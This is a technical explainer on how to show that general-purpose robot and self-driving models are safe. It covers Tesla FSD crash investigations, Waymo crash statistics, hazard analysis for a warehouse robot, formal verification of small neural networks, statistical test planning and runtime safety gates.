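Tesla's supervised driving software, FSD, is the best-documented case on public roads. In March 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an engineering analysis of how FSD handles poor visibility (NHTSA, 2026). The software should detect when its cameras' view is poor and alert the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, which involved conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust or fog, it did not detect the problem or give an alert until immediately before impact.

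This looks like a common-cause failure. FSD "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras", according to the regulator, quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, so glare can degrade both the driving and the warning. About 3.2 million cars have the software, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The regulator is reviewing nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla changed the warning system after that death, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July, when the regulator asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

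A separate investigation from October 2025 concerns traffic violations. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) cites 58 complaints and incident reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, cars entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The counts don't show whether the software missed the red light or detected it but drove on. Those failures need different repairs, so an investigator would want the network's record of the traffic light as well as the video.

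These cases are weaker evidence about end-to-end driving than they may appear. Some of the poor-visibility crashes may have happened before Tesla moved to a single network. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* on two Teslas stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, but Tesla had redacted the reasons they were stationary. Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but redaction also limits what anyone can learn from these, and the system engaged may have been Autopilot, which is older.

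Driving software can be engaged in a crash without being at fault. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the software, as Campbell reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

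### Failures that general models reduce

The strongest case for general models is with objects outside the class list (see the table), because a general model may have learned about ladders, for example, from the web. Li and colleagues credit VLAs with adapting to new objects and places in ways that specialised robots could not for decades. GPT-6 Astra's large lead on RoboDojo's tasks without demonstrations supports this. Waymo gives a burning vehicle as an example of a situation that needs context, but does not report how often its model helps.

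Sawada and Kasahara's tests include a more direct comparison. With all six mild changes applied at once, PredVLA, a policy with 0.68 million parameters, succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, mainly because it failed when instructions were reworded. VLA-JEPA, with 2.8 billion parameters, succeeded in 87%.

Small models can also handle reworded instructions well. *CoBoVLA* (2026) presents a model with 0.25 billion parameters that completed 81% of reworded tasks, while a model 19 times as large completed 76%. The test procedures differed slightly, so the lead is uncertain, but the small model was clearly competitive. An operator whose only complaint is that the robot misunderstands workers may not need a very large model.

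### A hazard analysis without a list of outputs

Engineers usually start a hazard analysis from what a component can output. A VLA can output far too many different movements for that, so the analysis has to start from the harm and work backwards. The third step of the procedure below comes from system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT.

1. List the harms. For the warehouse robot, they might be hitting a person, trapping a hand, dropping a box on someone, tipping a shelf, blocking a fire exit and starting a battery fire.

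2. Describe the dangerous state before each harm in terms that a sensor can measure. For hitting a person, it is a person closer to the robot than its stopping distance.

3. Ask how a command could lead to that state. The robot may move when it should stay still, fail to move or brake when it should, act too early or too late, or continue for too long or stop too soon. These four questions cover any movement, whatever model produced it.

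4. Look for causes of each dangerous command, using the eight failures in the table. Six harms, four kinds of command and eight causes give 192 questions, which a team can work through in a few days. People can also cause these failures deliberately, by tampering with a model's training data, camera view or instructions.

5. Turn each plausible answer into a test. For "the gripper closes where a box used to be", remove the box after the camera has taken its image and put a padded dummy hand there. Test changes separately and then together, and count how often the dangerous state occurs, even when the robot completes its task.

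6. Name whatever would prevent the harm if the model were wrong, such as a ceiling camera or a failure detector. List the power supplies, sensors, training data and base models that it shares with the VLA. If it shares the sensor that caused the failure, don't count it as protection against that failure.

7. Record what nobody could answer or test, and restrict the robot accordingly. If nobody has tested the arm near children, the operator should keep the robot away from visitors. Repeat the affected steps after every update, near miss or change to the building, and add any failure that fits none of the eight rows.

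## What can be proved about the model and the system around it

Tests check particular scenes, and the warehouse robot will meet others. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set leads to a bad output. It works well for many small networks, but nobody can yet do it for a whole VLA, partly because the models are too large and partly because nobody can write down what to prove. Engineers can still prove useful things about smaller parts of the robot.

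### Bounding a tiny network by hand

A verifier starts with a network Φ, a set X of possible inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs. It tries to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

which is the definition in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). For images, the most common property is robustness to small changes. X contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains every output with a different label. There are far too many such images to try one by one. The verifier instead pushes the whole set through the network together, calculating a lower and an upper bound for every number in each layer.

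Suppose a tiny network decides when the warehouse robot brakes. Its inputs are the distance d to the nearest object ahead, in metres, and a number c between −1 and 1 that a larger model supplies. The first layer calculates

h₁ = max(0, 3.5 − 2d + c)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 + d + c)

and the second calculates y = h₁ − h₂. The robot brakes if y is above zero.

The operator wants a proof that the robot brakes for anything within 20 centimetres, whatever the value of c. So d runs from 0 to 0.2 and c from −1 to 1. The lowest possible h₁ is 3.5 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.1. The highest possible h₂ is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.7. Therefore y is at least 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

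If the operator extends the range to 50 centimetres, the lowest h₁ is 1.5, the highest h₂ is 2, and the bound on y falls to −0.5. The proof fails, although y never drops below 1.5. The bound is too low because it combines h₁ at c = −1 with h₂ at c = 1, and c can't have both values at once.

Splitting the range of c solves this. With c between −1 and 0, h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is at most 1. With c between 0 and 1, h₁ is at least 2.5 and h₂ is at most 2. In both cases y is at least 0.5, so the robot always brakes. The best verifiers split ranges automatically, but 30 rounds of halving can produce a billion cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so all known methods take very long in the worst cases.

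Verifiers can also track that h₁ and h₂ share the same c. When c is between 0 and 1, it cancels out, leaving y = 3 − 3d, which is at least 1.5. Many verifiers do this with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point plus limited movement along fixed directions.

### What current tools can prove

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on shared problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the stated property or finding a counterexample.

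| Networks | Parameters | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 each | Ten rules about the advice | 139 proved and 47 counterexamples, out of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| MetaRoom, which recognises objects for indoor robots | 0.5 to 7.4 million | The label survives a small camera movement | 93 proved and 6 counterexamples, out of 100 |
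| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | None proved and 36 counterexamples, out of 45 |

What a tool can prove depends on a network's architecture as well as its size. The winner proved every property of VGG-16 but only 62% of the properties of transformers about 1,800 times smaller. One other tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. But the test's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the test can't expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Transformers, which VLAs are built from, are harder partly because their attention layers multiply varying quantities together, which loosens the bounds.

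The proved properties are also modest. In the MetaRoom test, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre. A forklift that knocks a camera bracket may move the camera by centimetres. These proofs wouldn't cover a shift that large, or the camera movements that made so many VLAs fail in simulation.

A proof also applies only to the network that the verifier analysed. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round. Compiling can change the movements a model produces, as it did with π0.5. An engineer should therefore verify the version that will run on the robot, or prove that it is equivalent to the verified original.

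Verification tools are improving quickly. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven took part in 2026. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026. It settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner and gave no wrong answers.

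### Why a VLA is too large to verify

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, some 65,000 times as many as the larger of those vision transformers. Work on language models has so far reached only parts of much smaller ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates bounds for individual attention layers near the input of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but not for the text the whole model produces.

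Random sampling makes the problem larger because a flow-matching VLA starts from noise, which a verifier would have to treat as additional input. For an action chunk of 50 movements with seven numbers each, that adds 350 inputs. The verifier must then carry its bounds through π0.7's action expert five times, and they probably get looser each time. A token model can avoid randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but seven tokens with 256 options each still allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ sequences.

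Proving that one movement is safe would also not be enough, because each movement changes the next image. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which researchers verified a small neural controller for emergency braking together with a mathematical model of the vehicle. Verifying a VLA this way would require a mathematical model that also predicts what the camera sees from every new position.

### Why nobody can write down what to prove

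Even if a verifier could check any network in a second, the warehouse operator would still have to specify what to prove. The rule "never drive into a person" refers to people and distances, but a VLA receives pixels. No formula picks out the images that contain a person, which is why detectors have to be learned.

Spoken orders have a similar problem. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every string, unless the permitted inputs have a compact mathematical description. The operator could provide one by accepting only orders of the form "bring two blue boxes from aisle six to bench three". Five quantities, four colours, 12 aisles and six benches give 1,440 possible orders, which are easy to check. But the worker could no longer add instructions outside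 that form, such as "and go round the wet patch".

Researchers have tried other substitutes for a full description. One set of competition problems uses a second network that generates a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the car ahead. The verifier can then prove claims about distance, but only for scenes the second network can generate. For another set, the designers convert some rewordings of a sentence to points in a 30-dimensional space, draw a box around them and ask whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. A rewording they didn't try may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

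Zheng and colleagues note that even "maintain a safe distance" is vague until someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the mode of operation. They suggest using foundation models to draft formal requirements, but warn that a draft can be logically valid and still omit an important exception. People who know the warehouse should review the draft.

| Property | Can anyone write it as a formula? | Can current tools prove it for a large VLA? |
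|---|---|---|
| One step never moves the gripper more than 5 centimetres sideways | Yes | Yes, for a token model whose decoder has no larger value |
| Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 never changes the gripper command | Yes | No, because the model is too large |
| The robot never drives towards a person in the image | Not in terms of pixels | No |
| The robot does whatever a worker asks, safely | No | No |

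Faster verifiers could eventually prove the property about pixel changes. They wouldn't help with the person in the image or the worker's request, because in those cases there is no statement to prove.

### Verifying a small network that has the last word

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids both problems by moving the safety decision into a much smaller network. It splits the policy in two. A large controller, which can be a VLA, takes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of context numbers. A small safety module combines those numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as a laser scanner, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters in the indoor tests.

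The verifier checks only the safety module, which has to be safe for every possible context, as the tiny braking network had to be for every c. The result therefore holds even if the controller gets the scene completely wrong. The verifier relies only on each context number being between −1 and 1, and a function at the controller's output keeps the numbers in that range.

The requirements are easy to write because they concern distances and positions. The indoor robot has 11 laser rays spread over the half-circle in front of it and must follow five rules. One forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all read 20 centimetres or less. A thin pole that blocks only one of those three rays wouldn't trigger the rule as written.

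The verifier divides the module's possible inputs into regions and certifies those where it finds no violation. In the other regions, a runtime check called a shield replaces unsafe actions.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without and with the shield | Runs with a violation, without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
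| Indoor, VLA controller | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |

The shield removed every violation, but it lowered the VLA version's success rate by 12 percentage points while changing only about 1% of its actions. Perhaps one forced turn is often enough to make a run fail.

The certificate is weaker than the proof for the tiny network, because this verifier samples points within each region. It gives 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. If the VLA version met all possible inputs equally often, the guarantee would still allow unsafe choices in

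0.5% × 91.2% ≈ 0.46%

of steps, or about 66 an hour at four steps a second. A robot that spends most of its time in a few kinds of situation gets an even weaker guarantee. The simulated runs were much better than this limit, but the certificate doesn't promise that they will stay so. With only 2,000 parameters, an exact verifier could probably recheck each region.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot that used a language model and the laser scanner but no camera images. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and collided in 28% of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61% of runs either way. Eighteen runs is a small sample, since a robot that collides in one run in ten would still have a 15% chance of no collisions in 18 runs.

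The result also depends on accurate scanner readings. If a ray gets no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so an object that reflects the laser badly could look like open space. The module could then drive into it without breaking any verified rule. The software also averages up to five scans, taken ten times a second. If someone steps close to the robot, the average may not fall below 20 centimetres until all five scans include them, half a second later. This delay matters little for a robot moving at 25 centimetres a second, but the warehouse robot would travel a metre in that time.

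Rules about distances also leave out hazards that depend on what an object is. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup placed near the edge of a table.

### When proofs about parts add up to a safe system

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should verify the checkable parts of a whole machine and the interfaces between them, and shouldn't have to prove a general-purpose model correct before using it. Each part gets a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a similar move from proofs completed in advance to modular checks during operation. These checks often use control barrier functions, which keep a robot within a safe set of states.

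Zheng and colleagues offer a research agenda and don't work through a complete argument for a real machine. For such an argument to succeed, every assumption needs support from another part's guarantee or from evidence about the physical world. Information must also keep its meaning as it passes between parts, since a planner can't avoid a pedestrian whom the perception model left out. The unverified model must be unable to bypass the checked parts, and the guarantees together must imply the claim about the whole machine.

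For the warehouse robot, the claim could be that it always stops before it touches a person in its path. The VLA proposes a speed, and a short program called a gate compares it with the distance d from a laser scanner. The gate allows speed v only if

vT + v²/(2a) + w(T + v/a) + e ≤ d

and otherwise brakes. T is the longest delay before the brakes act, including the wait for the next scan, and a is the braking deceleration. The first two terms are the distance the robot travels before it stops. The third is how far a person walking towards it at speed w gets in that time, and e is the scanner's largest error.

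With v = 2 metres per second, T = 0.2 seconds, a = 2 metres per second squared, w = 1.6 metres per second and e = 5 centimetres, the robot needs

0.4 + 1.0 + 1.92 + 0.05 = 3.37 metres

of clear space. The claim follows if all six of these statements are true:

| Statement | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The gate brakes whenever the formula fails, whatever the VLA outputs | Proof about a few lines of code | A hardware fault |
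| Every wheel command passes through the gate | Inspection of the wiring and software | A maintenance mode that bypasses it |
| The scanner never overstates a distance by more than 5 centimetres | Measurements with different clothes and materials | Glass, or a person lying below the laser |
| The brakes act within 0.2 seconds | Timing analysis and measurements | An overloaded processor |
| The robot slows by at least 2 metres per second squared | Braking tests with full loads | A wet floor or worn tyres |
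| People approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, and nobody is hidden closer than d | Observation of the warehouse | Someone running, or stepping out from between shelves |

Only the gate's behaviour has a full mathematical proof. Most of the other evidence comes from measurement, so the claim about the whole robot is no more certain than those measurements.

The argument relies on the VLA to follow an instruction, even though the first statement lets it output anything. The worker asked the robot to go round a wet patch, and if the VLA ignores this, the robot may brake on a wet floor and stop too late. The operator can remove this dependence by assuming wet-floor braking everywhere. If wet-floor deceleration is 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 5.97 metres of clear space at full speed, and it will often have to drive more slowly.

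A worker hidden behind a shelf is harder to deal with, because the scanner correctly reports an empty aisle. The gate could treat every gap between shelves as if someone were about to step out of it. The robot would then have to slow to about half a metre per second when a gap is a metre ahead, even on a dry floor. Cameras above the aisles could allow higher speeds, but their accuracy would need its own row in the table. The gate should also treat a missing laser reading as an obstacle, which is the opposite of what the software on Corsi and colleagues' robot does.

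This covers only one of the harms in the hazard analysis. The arm could still drop a box on someone's foot, and a robot that never moved would satisfy the claim. But with these changes, none of the six statements depends on what the VLA has learned. The operator could install a new version of the VLA without redoing this part of the argument if they first confirm that its commands still pass through the gate and that it doesn't slow the gate's processor.

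## Calculating how much testing is enough

Nobody can yet prove that the VLA itself is safe, so the warehouse operator has to run trials. A short calculation gives the number of trials needed to support a particular claim.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

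(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three: after n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials. The 20 trials common in robot papers show very little, since by the exact formula in *Physical AI* even 20 clean ones leave a failure rate of up to 13.9% possible.

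A good robot can still fail such a test by bad luck. If its real failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A plan that allows a few failures needs more trials but rejects fewer good robots.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the real rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
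|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | Over 99% |

The operator has to choose a row before testing starts. An operator who plans for no failures, gets one and then moves down a row has given the robot two chances to pass. If engineers fix the cause of a failure, the count starts again because the robot has changed.

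Trials also have to be independent, and robot trials often aren't, because they share a set-up, an operator or lighting conditions. If each session has 100 trials and outcomes within a session have a correlation of just 0.05, then 30,000 trials provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. The bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,700. Many short sessions on different days are better than a few long ones.

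### Showing that one policy beats another

Comparing two policies takes more trials than many people expect. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare failures require far more. By the same formula, showing that a new policy fails once in 2,000 trials and the old one once in 1,000 takes about 47,000 trials of each.

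Sequential tests reduce the number of trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one that starts by assuming the new policy is no better than the old one. *Physical AI* reports that a test of this kind can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't allow early stopping, because a tester who checks after every trial will eventually see a favourable result by chance.

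Recording more than success or failure also reduces the testing needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines this approach with sequential testing. The warehouse operator could record how close the robot came to a person in each trial. Two policies with no collisions may differ clearly in this distance after a few hundred trials.

### The same calculation for cars

The classic version for driving dates from 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

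3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's method. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show that the cars are safe through test driving alone before releasing them.

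### Results from driverless fleets

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in that first calculation. It still doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, though it has enough for more common outcomes.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
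|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. The first is wide because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

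Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

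An outside study supports the direction of these results, but its crash rates for human drivers are very different. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

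Human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles according to the study, and 6.71 according to Waymo. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busier districts, while the study used the whole urban area. Waymo's vehicles do much better than human drivers on either figure, but the choice of comparison group is a bigger reason for caution than the confidence intervals.

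The same study found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than the human rate in Austin. That estimate was based on only two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference, since airbags deploy in them too and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. None of the figures cover motorways or snow.

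Waymo's record doesn't measure a general model on its own. Waymo pools all its software releases, and its current design puts a validation layer over a jointly trained model, so the record can't show how an end-to-end model without such a layer would perform. Teoh and colleagues could not make the comparison for other companies because those companies publish little or no mileage.

### More than a million combinations

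Suppose ten conditions affect the warehouse robot, such as lighting, floor, clutter and the state of the box, and each has four values. They combine in

4^10 = 1,048,576

ways. Trying each once, at two minutes a trial, would keep one robot busy for four years. With the 1,440 fixed orders from the verification example, there would be about 1.5 billion cases, and free-form speech has no limit at all.

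Under the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit on the average failure rate however many combinations of scene and order exist, as long as scenes and orders come up in the test as often as they do in use. But a low average can still include a combination that always fails and comes up once in 20,000 jobs. A robot that accepts any order will also get new kinds of order as workers discover what it can do, and last month's average won't apply to them.

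A narrow person detector faces the same lighting and clutter as a vision-language-action (VLA) model, but workers' instructions don't affect its output. Engineers can also rerun the detector on stored images overnight, while each VLA test requires a new physical trial.

Engineers can at least cover every pair of values. There are 720 pairs, and each scene contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough. This would miss failures that occur only with three or more unusual conditions at once.

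It is also hard to say in advance which combinations belong in the operational design domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but rarely how the conditions depend on one another. They propose building the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 that falls with distance from it, and the scores combine as

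α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x))

A new condition x is inside the domain if α(x) exceeds a threshold. The operator could use this to find jobs unlike anything in the tests. The method works for quantities such as brightness and speed, but there is no obvious way to place a spoken order on a numerical scale.

### Getting more from fewer trials

Stratified sampling divides jobs into groups and puts most of the trials where the harm can happen. Suppose the arm can hurt someone only when a person is within reach, which is true in 2% of jobs. To keep the overall rate below one in 10,000, the rate within that group has to be below

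0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005

or one in 200, which takes only 600 clean trials instead of 30,000. This assumes that the other 98% of jobs really are harmless and that the 2% is right. If people are within reach in 4% of jobs, the same 600 trials support only one in 5,000.

Simulation makes trials cheap, but it assumes that the simulator fails whenever the real robot would. The error from this assumption has a limit:

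real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses

Engineers can measure the last term only by running the same scenes in simulation and in the real world, and the rule of three applies to these paired trials too. If 300 paired trials reveal no failure that the simulator missed, the term could still be as high as 1%, even after a billion clean simulated runs. Matching real results for earlier robots isn't enough to show that a simulator will be accurate for new ones. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a simulator, SimplerEnv, that matched real results well on the set-ups its designers built it for but failed to predict how recent general models would perform.

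Simulation is better for finding failures than for counting them. In a deliberate search, a program varies the lighting, the objects and the wording, and keeps the changes that bring the gripper closer to a simulated hand. This can expose in a day a failure that random trials would take years to reach. The result isn't a failure rate, because the program chose the scenes for being dangerous. To get a rate, engineers have to estimate how often each scene occurs. If someone reaches into the shelf as the gripper closes once in 5,000 jobs, and 300 trials of this with a dummy hand are clean, it adds at most

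0.01 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 500,000

to the failure rate per job. The sum assumes that the search has found every important kind of failure, which is the weakest assumption of the three because nothing in the results can confirm it.

### What survives an update

Trials completed before an update tested the old model, so the strictest approach is to start counting again from zero. Few developers could repeat all their trials after every release, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse some of the earlier evidence.

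One approach extrapolates from the trend in earlier tests. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trend models to data on when human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that extrapolation may provide confidence in a new version, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recommends it only for planning tests. The second view is safer, because extrapolation assumes that the next update will resemble earlier ones, and a switch from separate models to a VLA does not.

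Conservative Bayesian inference starts instead from how confident the engineers already are, and assumes the worst about everything they don't know. Suppose they are 90% sure that the new version fails at most once in 100,000 trials. The worst case for the other 10% is a rate just above the limit of one in 10,000, because clean trials take longest to rule that out. After n clean trials, their confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least

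0.9e^(−n/100,000) ÷ [0.9e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1e^(−n/10,000)]

which reaches 95% after about 8,300 trials. If they start only 50% sure, they need about 33,000, so the method saves nothing. A researcher who has worked on these methods makes the general point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post: confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that came before it.

Engineers therefore need separate evidence for the initial 90%. They can run the old and new versions on the same recorded images, then physically test the scenes where the two versions produce different movements. Evidence about parts that didn't change, such as the gate, still applies if the new model can't affect them. A developer's record is also some evidence. Teoh and colleagues note that successive studies found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below those of human drivers as the Google project became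 Waymo and its software changed. This is a reason to trust that company's release process, but a warehouse operator installing its first VLA has no such record.

Staged release limits the harm if the confidence proves misplaced. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer keeps the risk small at first and expands use as safe operation accumulates. A warehouse, for example, could run one robot for a month and then five.

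### A test plan for the warehouse robot

Suppose the operator sets a limit of one collision with a person per 10 million encounters, where an encounter is any time someone is in the robot's path. At 1,000 encounters a day, that is about one collision every 27 years. Nobody can test this rate directly, so the plan splits the target between the model and the gate, which both versions keep.

| | Narrow version | General version |
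|---|---|---|
| Limit for the model | 1 dangerous command in 10,000 encounters | 1 in 1,000, for each of 12 kinds of order |
| Test of the model | 77,500 recorded encounters, with at most three missed people | 7,750 physical encounters with a moving dummy for each kind, with at most three failures in each |
| Limit for the gate | 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 failure in 10,000 |
| Test of the gate | 3,000 clean approaches | 30,000 clean approaches |
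| Dropped boxes, at most 1 in 100 | 775 lifts with each of four arm skills, with at most three drops in each | 775 lifts of each of four kinds of box, with at most three drops in each |
| Robot time | About 100 hours | About 3,650 hours |

The narrow version needs little robot time because engineers can test the detector on recordings, although collecting them from one building takes 78 days. The route planner is ordinary software that engineers can check overnight on generated maps. The general version needs 93,000 physical encounters, which at two minutes each take 3,100 hours, or 13 days with ten robots running day and night. A VLA with a real failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass the test for all 12 kinds of order about nine times in ten.

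The twelve kinds could include fetching, putting away, going round an obstacle and correcting an earlier order. People who haven't seen the training data should write the wording. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, so at least one of the 12 could easily be wrong. Being 95% confident in all 12 at once takes about 11,200 encounters of each kind.

To test the gate, the operator replaces the model with a simple program that always demands full speed towards the dummy. The general version has the stricter limit here because the gate stays the same when the VLA changes, so the operator has to run those 500 hours only once. Multiplying the two limits assumes that the gate works as well in scenes where the model fails as it does elsewhere, so the operator should repeat the approaches in the scenes where the model fails.

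When engineers update the detector, they can retest it on the recordings without using a robot, adding new recordings so that nobody tunes the detector to the test. Updating the VLA means repeating the full plan, which takes another 3,100 hours. If good evidence already makes the operator 90% sure that the updated VLA fails no more than once in 10,000 encounters, 830 encounters of each kind without a failure are enough, or about 330 hours in total. However, a VLA that fails once in 10,000 encounters has only a 37% chance of completing this shorter test without a failure, and after a failure the operator should go back to the full plan.

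The easiest way to shorten the test plan is to limit what the VLA controls. If it moves only the arm, and only when the wheels are stopped and nobody is within reach, the plan no longer needs to include the 93,000 encounters. The operator then has to test whatever checks that nobody is within reach.

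## Limiting what the system can do while it runs

A component that checks whether anyone is within the arm's reach is an example of runtime assurance. An unverified controller, such as a VLA, proposes a movement, and a simpler, verified component permits, alters or replaces it. Most designs of this kind descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, describes how the architecture spread to flight control and spacecraft.

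As with the gate in the verification example, developers can then retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument for the checking component. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one widely used way of certifying these components removes this advantage. An operator could also lose it by measuring the check's failure rate only in situations the old model got into, because a new model may get into others.

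### Switching to a fallback controller

In a switching design, the check predicts what the machine's state will be if it carries out the model's command. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule:

action = the model's command, if the predicted state is safe; otherwise the fallback controller's command

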